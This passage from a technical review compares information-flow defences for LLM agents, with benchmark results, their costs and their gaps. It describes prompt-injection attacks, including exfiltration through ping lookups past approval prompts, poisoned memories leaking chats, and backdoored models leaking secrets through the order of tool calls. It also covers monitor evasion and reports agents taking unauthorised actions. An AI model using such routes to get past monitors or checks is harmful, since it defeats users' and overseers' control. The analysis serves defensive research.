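where TCR stands for task completion rate. The human-intervention load is the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks.

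Suppose the mail assistant attempts four tasks. It completes one with no approvals, one with a single approval and one with three, and fails the fourth. Then TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%, which is also the rate with unlimited approvals. The load is 4.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo without attacks, repeating each experiment five times. All the protected agents used the policies from the FIDES tests. PRUDENTIA is the version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies.

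| Model and agent | No approvals | At most one per task | Unlimited | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, unprotected | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, labels and checks only | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5, PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o, unprotected | 28.0% | 63.1% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, labels and checks only | 38.4% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 39.4 |
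| GPT-4o, FIDES | 50.3% | 54.6% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA | 42.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, FIDES's task completion rate is 22 percentage points higher than the unprotected agent's if neither gets any human approvals. In the usual comparison, security would appear to lower task completion by 15 points, from 72.3% for the unprotected agent to 57.1% for FIDES.

PRUDENTIA does best with GPT-5, needing about seven approvals for the whole benchmark. With GPT-4o, it completes fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES does and has three times the approval load, so the benefit of showing the planner its policies seems to depend on the model's ability to use them. Running PRUDENTIA with GPT-4o also cost 4 to 6 cents for an average task, four to ten times as much as with labels and checks alone, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this.

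The load probably understates how often a user would be interrupted, because it leaves out failed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent repeatedly attempted calls that the policy check rejected, and each attempt would have triggered an approval request. Leaving out failed tasks also makes a low load hard to interpret when an agent completes few tasks, as FIDES did with GPT-4o.

No users took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run and would refuse calls that came from an attack. They acknowledge that people review calls to catch the model's own mistakes, which a label check can't detect. A company that wants to catch those mistakes would still need some of the approvals that the measure treats as unnecessary.

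On WASP, Kolluri and colleagues ran attacks with GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. Attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded in 15–29% of GitLab cases and 36–61% of Reddit cases, depending on the model. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent with every model. But WASP's tasks, such as commenting and upvoting, don't require the planner to read untrusted text, so WASP doesn't include the tasks hardest for a system of this kind.

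### What the checks cost

Several studies ran the same agent on AgentDojo with its policy checks on and off. The table gives the share of tasks completed without attacks and without human approvals. For FIDES, the shares are averages over the four settings, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| System and model | Tasks | Checks off | Checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
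| FIDES, GPT-4o | All 97 | 61% | 52% | 3 by AgentDojo's count, 0 by Costa and colleagues' |
| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | All 97 | 53% | 28% | 0 of 949 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 16 in banking | 67% | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| TypeGuard | 21 in Slack | 71% | 38% | 0 of 105 |

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL but quote the results for TypeGuard, a Haskell system that uses the LIO library. The drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows, because the studies used different models, tasks and policies. SPA's drop is large partly because SPA requires trusted arguments, whereas FIDES mostly checks only the planner's decision. About 53% of SPA's runs ended when the checker rejected the plan.

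The FIDES figures date from 2025, and better models have since narrowed the gap. Even then, o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks with checks on, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of the 97 tasks as data-dependent, so a perfect model would be guaranteed to complete only the other 77, or 79%. PRUDENTIA's 72.7% with GPT-5 is not far below that.

RANDORI, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in the LLMbda calculus, is not in the table because its label checks are always on. They tested it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without checks and roughly twice as many as CaMeL with them. With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around CaMeL's 67% completion rate is ±23 points, so a real difference between RANDORI and CaMeL without checks could easily go unnoticed.

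Part of this result comes from RANDORI's `endorse` operation. Three of the banking tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file, which is impossible without an endorsement. When Garby and colleagues removed the operation, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

#### Attacks that fail before any check

Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking setting, the attack requires a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. An agent that writes its program before reading any data generally resists those attacks without tracking labels.

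*SPA* shows the same effect. With checks off, its agent still planned before reading, and only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. The checks stopped those four but reduced the share of completed tasks by 25 percentage points. That tradeoff looks poor on this benchmark, but most of the attacks are designed to add new actions. Planning alone would be less effective against a false account number, as on the Acme invoice.

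All four of those attacks involved the same banking task, in which the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. Attacks on this task also succeeded twice against CaMeL when its checks were turned off. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The program was fixed in advance, but the file's author could choose which tools it called.

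### APPA's separate tests

Kravchenko and colleagues did not use AgentDojo to evaluate APPA, their system for recovering from blocked calls. They argue that its attack texts already fail against current models, so a defence has nothing to improve, and that its tasks end too soon to show whether an agent can continue after reading untrusted data. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those in the tables.

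The evaluation used AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks on poisoned memory, hijacked agents and data theft, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office scenarios. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Half the runs used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data, so that zero successful attacks could not simply mean that the model had ignored them.

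The study comprised 6,600 runs, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 that used the full APPA system. APPA completed 64–77% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87–91% of the Bench-Corp tasks, depending on the model and prompt. On Bench-Corp, versions of APPA and FIDES with permissive policies completed 90–92.5% of tasks, but 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded against them. Much of APPA's task completion depends on its recovery steps. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Bench-Corp completion fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary branches for reading untrusted data.

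The comparison with FIDES is less convincing. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and attacks succeeded in 26–35% of the Bench-Corp runs that used them. Those policies omitted several rules that the benchmark enforces, such as sending a document only once or only after an earlier step. The result shows the effect of an incomplete policy, which any of these systems could have.

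### Successful attacks on systems with a proof

Two of the 1,296 attacks on RANDORI (144 combinations, each run three times on each of three models) succeeded, even though Lean has checked its noninterference theorems. Both were the same attack on GPT-5.2. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent's program endorsed the contents and paid. The theorem that covers programs with endorsements protects only confidentiality, and this attack violated integrity. Without `endorse`, the interpreter blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked a genuine one.

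Other attacks counted as successes for different reasons:

- **The checker counted a blocked action.** Two of the attacks that AgentDojo's code recorded against SPA in tests with several requests came from runs in which SPA had rejected the plan.
- **The policy allowed the action.** In the FIDES tests, an agent that had read untrusted text could still send a Slack message if it contained no link and every recipient could read its contents.
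- **The attack changed only the text.** One travel attack tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. CaMeL's agent quoted the hotel's reviews word for word, and the benchmark's code found the attacker's phrase in the answer. TACIT's only failure in 1,926 trials had the same cause.

Costa and colleagues inspected the three attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successful against FIDES and discounted all of them for similar reasons. Their reasons accurately describe what FIDES guarantees, but a user might still object to a permitted Slack message that an attacker wrote.

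Garby and colleagues note that FIDES, CaMeL, TACIT and RANDORI all fail on similar cases, and take this as a sign that these cases mark the limit of information-flow defences. This seems right for the payment file, since labels can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one with the same source. But all four systems were tested on the same benchmark, so their failures would look alike even if a different benchmark could reveal others.

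### How much a score of zero proves

CaMeL and RANDORI show that a system's benchmark score has little to do with whether it has a proof. CaMeL's monitor has two known leaks, but no AgentDojo attack tries to exploit them, and CaMeL with its checks on stopped every attack in Garby and colleagues' reruns. Two attacks succeeded against RANDORI, even though it has a machine-checked proof.

A theorem covers every text an attacker could write, but it guarantees only that the agent will follow the policy. It doesn't show that the policy is sensible or that the agent can finish any work. A benchmark can test both, and it can also reveal programming errors in parts of the software that the proof doesn't cover. Its results apply only to the attacks and tasks it contains.

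Those attacks are mostly fixed texts, written before the defence existed. An attacker who knew the policies would look for harmful actions the policies allow, such as corrupting a summary or getting the user to endorse a message. *SPA* acknowledges that Tool Knowledge is a weak test of attacks stored in memory until a later request. When its researchers deliberately showed stored values to later planners, the attack rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

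AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. For example, if any attack arrived in the body of an email, they marked all email bodies as untrusted. Every attack therefore arrived with the correct label. The tests show that FIDES tracks labels and enforces its policies, but they don't measure how often a company would mislabel its own data.

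Seeing no successful attacks in APPA's 1,320 runs leaves some uncertainty, even about attacks of the same kind. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the runs repeat only 44 task designs, and if each design counts once, the upper limit is closer to 7%.

Counts of completed tasks can also mislead. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted subject lines from the planner, which guessed that a transaction was suspicious because the amount was large. The planner then changed the password, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

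### What is available to developers

By mid-2026 some of this work had reached software that developers can install. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes four pieces, which differ in how finished they are:

| Software | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Tracks labels, hides untrusted results, queries a quarantined model and checks tool calls | Part of the core Python package; developers switch it on |
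| GitHub's tool server | Attaches labels to the results it returns | Available; off unless the client requests it |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | Keeps a label for its context and checks some calls | Experimental; covers selected GitHub tools |
| Labelling gateway | Adds labels and policies to tool servers that lack them | Open-source prototype |

GitHub's server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. These labels are enough to stop an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year earlier, in which an issue in a public repository contained a request for information from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy prevents it from posting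 anything publicly.

The gateway can express finer rules. For example, before the agent posts to a Teams channel, one policy looks up the channel's members and applies much the same test as the FIDES rule for email. If the message fails the test, the policy prompts the user and lists the people who would gain access.

For every tool on a new server, a developer has to describe the structure of the tool's results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests a shortcut that uses the hints many MCP tools already carry. A client could always allow a read-only tool that has no contact with the outside world, and always ask the user before calling a tool marked as destructive. Microsoft also plans to propose a standard way to send labels and policies through MCP, so that agents and servers from different companies could use each other's labels.

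## What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the labels and policies a developer must write when connecting a new tool server are correct. They also assume that the tools, the software that runs the checks and the service that runs the model can be trusted. If one of these assumptions is false, the theorem remains true but no longer describes the system.

### The trusted computing base of an agent

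*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists what has to work correctly for an agent's guarantee to hold. For the mail assistant, the list would look like this:

- the operating system, and the sandbox that limits the assistant to its tools
- the policy for each tool
- the reference monitor, which is the code that allows or rejects each tool call
- the labels on mail and stored results, and the code that combines and checks them

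The trusted components do not include the model or most tools. The paper treats the model as a possible attacker of those components. If a malformed tool call could crash the monitor and then run unchecked, a model might produce one. The monitor therefore has to handle any input safely, as an operating system must handle any request from a hostile program.

The monitor must also see every action before it happens, and shared services make this difficult. Suppose a sandbox blocks network access but lets programs fetch software packages from an internal service. If that service makes arbitrary outbound requests, a program can use it to reach the internet. If the service also stores files, two programs in separate sandboxes can use it to exchange messages.

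Garby and colleagues point out that a flow-tracking guarantee covers only the flows that are tracked. Even their machine-checked interpreter depends on a correct compiler, operating system and processor. An agent written in Python also depends on every library loaded into the same process, because any of them could change a label in memory.

### Wrong labels

In FIDES, wrapper functions around the tools attach labels as the agent reads data. One wrapper can serve many tools, so a mistake in it can mislabel data from all of them. Later steps can't correct the mistake. If the wrapper labels an outsider's message T, everything the agent derives from it and from other trusted data is also T. A label that is too restrictive only blocks useful work, so a wrapper should apply the stricter label when the correct one is unclear.

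Costa and colleagues suggest basing integrity labels on the sender's address, which mail servers can authenticate. But authentication shows only where a message came from. A colleague's genuine message may quote an outsider's instruction, and someone who has stolen the colleague's account can send authenticated mail from it.

The user's request can cause the same problem. FIDES normally labels it trusted and public, although a designer can choose other labels. If the user pastes in a paragraph from an outsider's email, that paragraph is labeled trusted. If the request mentions that the company will cancel Project X, that fact is labeled public, and the confidentiality check would allow it to be sent to anyone.

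Labels can also get lost in storage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a malicious document or web page added instructions to the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server in the URL of an invisible image. A labelled memory would have to store each entry with the label of whatever caused it, as SPA does for the results it saves.

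### Tools that do more than they declare

To label a tool's result, FIDES requires a declaration of which stored data the tool may read and which it may change. If the tool reads a secret that its developer didn't declare, the result gets a label that is too low. If the tool sends data somewhere the policy's author didn't know about, no check covers the transfer.

The coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without asking. Before contacting a computer, `ping` looks up its name on the network. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read a secret key and put it in a name for `ping` to look up, which would send the key to a server the attacker controlled.

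Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools differ from their descriptions. They compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers with the tools' code, and found a mismatch in 9.93%. They counted a mismatch if a tool's function differed from its description or if it had effects the description left out. In one illustration, a tool described as only looking up the weather also saves the city, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. Its developer may mean no harm, and many mismatches could arise because someone changed the code without updating the description.

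The share of tools that leak data must be well below 9.93%, since the most common problem was a tool that could do less than described. The count is also uncertain because a language model made the comparisons. To reduce bias, the researchers asked the model once whether the description matched and once whether it didn't, then had it resolve any disagreement between its answers. Still, some of these tools would defeat a policy that relies on descriptions. For example, a client that always allowed "read-only" tools would let the weather tool report a confidential travel plan.

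### Policies that miss what the user wants

A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly even if the policy is wrong. Writing a good policy is harder for an agent than for an ordinary application, because nobody knows the task in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. A suitable policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by then untrusted text from the issue may already be in the agent's context.

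*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a policy is correct if its formal rules and the instructions in ordinary language authorise the same actions in every state the system can reach. No program can check this reliably, because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, a user might say not to share anything sensitive with the partner firm. The formal policy needs a definition of "sensitive", but the user may never have decided whether a delayed delivery date counts.

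Existing systems that translate instructions into policies usually have a language model do it and don't validate the result. This puts a learned component back into the trusted computing base, but a person can at least read the policy before it takes effect. Policies are also easy to tighten, although it is hard to notice which permission to remove. As long as the enforcement code works and the rules keep their meaning, removing a permission never allows a previously forbidden action.

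A policy also needs actions whose effects are clear enough to write rules about. A rule for `send_message` can refer to the recipient, but an agent that operates a web browser produces only clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks the resulting web requests instead of the clicks and keystrokes themselves.

### Information from the provider's service

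The proofs assume that a model's reply depends only on the labelled conversation. In LLMbda, each reply is also an independent random draw, while in FIDES the model's input fully determines the reply. In practice, replies usually come from a service that handles many customers and may keep data between requests.

Suppose the service saves notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. On Monday the assistant reads a confidential thread, and the service saves a note that Project X ends in May. On Tuesday the agent's program clears the conversation, which lowers its label to public, and requests a letter to the partner firm. The letter mentions May because of the saved note, but the interpreter labels it public. The rule for `clear` is sound only if clearing the conversation leaves the model with no information from it.

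A cache can leak information through the timing of a reply, even if the text of the reply is unchanged. As a transformer reads a text, it computes vectors that attention uses again later, and services store them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If a service reused these vectors for any request that began with the same text, it would reply to those requests faster. An outsider could then guess the opening of a confidential document, submit it, and time the reply to learn whether someone else had recently sent that text. The reply's labels would be correct but would not cover its timing. Encrypted traffic can leak in a similar way, since encryption hides the words of a reply but usually not its approximate length.

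The draws would not be independent, as the proof assumes, if a service stored whole replies and reused them. In the earlier program that counts heads in two coin flips, the second flip would always match the first, so the program could never count exactly one head. Under the proof, that outcome has a probability of 0.42.

#### Mixing one user's data with another's

Programming errors can directly mix different users' data. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, argue that such bugs are inevitable in large programs that change quickly. They count 146,000 lines of code and 31 reported vulnerabilities in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models.

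An attack demonstrated on an older version of vLLM used a known vulnerability to replace the function that finds a request's key-value cache with one that always returned the first user's cache. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, sent greetings with their names at the same time, and both received a reply that greeted Alice. An information-flow monitor would have labelled the reply to Bob using only his conversation.

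Their defence, GIFT, applies information-flow control inside the service, with the owner of the data as the label:

1. Each user's text stays encrypted under that user's own key while the serving software schedules requests and moves data.
2. A trusted monitor of about 5,600 lines decrypts the text just before it reaches the GPU, the processor that runs the model.
3. The monitor tracks who owns each region of GPU memory, using rules worked out in advance for each small program that the GPU runs. No private data may have two owners.
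4. The monitor encrypts each result under its owner's key before returning it to the serving software.

GIFT reduced the number of requests the service could handle by between 4% and 10.7%, depending on the configuration. It doesn't address side channels such as timing, so an outsider could still learn something from a shared cache.

The model's own structure could also mix data between users, because services often process several users' requests in one batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a check for this. It gives each user a number and records, for every value in the computation, the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced it. A value that combines data from users 2 and 5 gets the pair (2, 5), and the check reports a leak because the two numbers differ. The check doesn't need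 to record every user involved, because the lowest and highest numbers always differ when there is more than one.

### A hostile model and a mistaken one

Garby and colleagues' confidentiality theorem allows the model to have any probability distribution over replies, so it would hold even for a model an attacker had trained to leak secrets, provided the other assumptions are true. Suppose such a model reads the thread about Project X and writes code that hides the cancellation date in the wording of a greeting to an outsider. The code runs under the conversation's secret label, so the greeting is labeled secret too, and a tool that accepts only public text rejects it.

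Integrity labels give much less protection against such a model. The label T records that the inputs came from trusted sources, but a model can make a bad decision from trusted inputs. Suppose the attacker trained the model to put a certain account number into every payment. The user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and the conversation contains only this request. The account number comes from the model's weights, but it appears in the model's program as an ordinary constant with a trusted label, so the payment tool's label check accepts it. The check would also accept the wrong amount if a model without malicious training misread 500 as 5,000.

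FIDES and LLMbda make different assumptions about the model, but neither prevents this payment:

| | FIDES | LLMbda |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Trusted | May behave in any way, if its replies depend only on the conversation |
| Tools | Trusted descriptions | Functions inside the program, written by a trusted developer |
| Secrets revealed by the choice of tool calls | Not covered | Covered, except through termination |
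| A bad decision in a trusted context | Any call the policy permits | Any call the policy permits |

FIDES trusts its model, and a hostile model could exploit that trust in two ways. Under the FIDES email rule, a decision made in a trusted context overrides the list of readers, so the model could send the whole mailbox to an outsider without reading any of it. It could also use the order of its tool calls to reveal a secret it had read. If outsiders can see which of eight tools it uses, each call conveys up to 3 bits, and twelve calls are enough for a ten-digit account number. An honest model would not do this deliberately, though it might leak a little by accident.

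Garby and colleagues claim that even a fully compromised model's program must comply with the policy. The claim holds only if the program contains no `endorse`, the tool library labels its sources correctly and every sensitive tool keeps its checks. They acknowledge that the calculus does not limit what an overly permissive planner can endorse.

Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can misread the user's intentions and cause similar harm even when all the data is trusted. The agent that changed a password after guessing that a large transaction was suspicious broke no rule, because its context was still trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in 2026 without an outside attacker directing them, so injected text was not the cause.

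Rules about the actions themselves can limit this kind of damage. A company could cap payments at 1,000 or allow them only to existing suppliers, regardless of the request's label. Costa and colleagues note that their planning loop could also check earlier calls, which would allow a daily limit on total payments. These rules work whether the planner is hostile or careless, but someone has to think of each harmful action in advance.

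### Harms that no label check detects

An attacker can also do harm without causing a forbidden tool call, most simply by getting a false statement into a summary. For example, the quarantined model may write that the partner firm has agreed to a price when it has not. FIDES would correctly label the summary untrusted, but the manager couldn't tell from the label which sentence is false.

The attacker may also try to persuade the user. FIDES normally treats an answer to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls, although a designer could add a check on answers. The attacker's message could lead the assistant to report that a supplier has changed its bank details. If the user believes this and asks the assistant to pay the new account, FIDES labels the account number trusted because it is now part of the user's request, even though the program contains no endorsement of it.

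Denial of service is also possible. An injected instruction can make an agent take extra steps or call expensive tools, and Costa and colleagues list higher operating costs among an attacker's possible goals. Strict checks can help such an attacker, since one message with few permitted readers can be enough to block a report. Termination-insensitive noninterference does not rule out denial of service, because a program that never finishes satisfies it.

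### What a partial guarantee rules out

The guarantees are still useful despite these gaps. If the assumptions hold and a tool requires a trusted decision and trusted arguments, text labelled untrusted can't cause a call to that tool or change its arguments. If the tool also checks that recipients are allowed to read the data, secret data can't reach anyone outside its list of readers through copying or computation. Together these rules prevent the original mailbox theft and every other attack that needs such a call or transfer. Costa and colleagues judge this enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

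The exclusion covers messages nobody has written yet and, unlike a filter's protection, doesn't weaken as an attacker sends more messages. An attacker who can't get past the label check has to find a wrong label, an undeclared effect, a gap in the policy or a bug, or else settle for a harm the policy permits. Developers can look for the first four and fix them without retraining the model.

One objection is that more capable models will find such weaknesses faster than developers do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that past escapes resulted from incomplete enforcement, such as shared services that no monitor checked, and don't show that containment is impossible. That is a fair reading, but the escapes don't show that complete enforcement is achievable either, and the paper concedes that it is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. A small monitor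 and a short list of tools would give a capable model fewer places to look for weaknesses.
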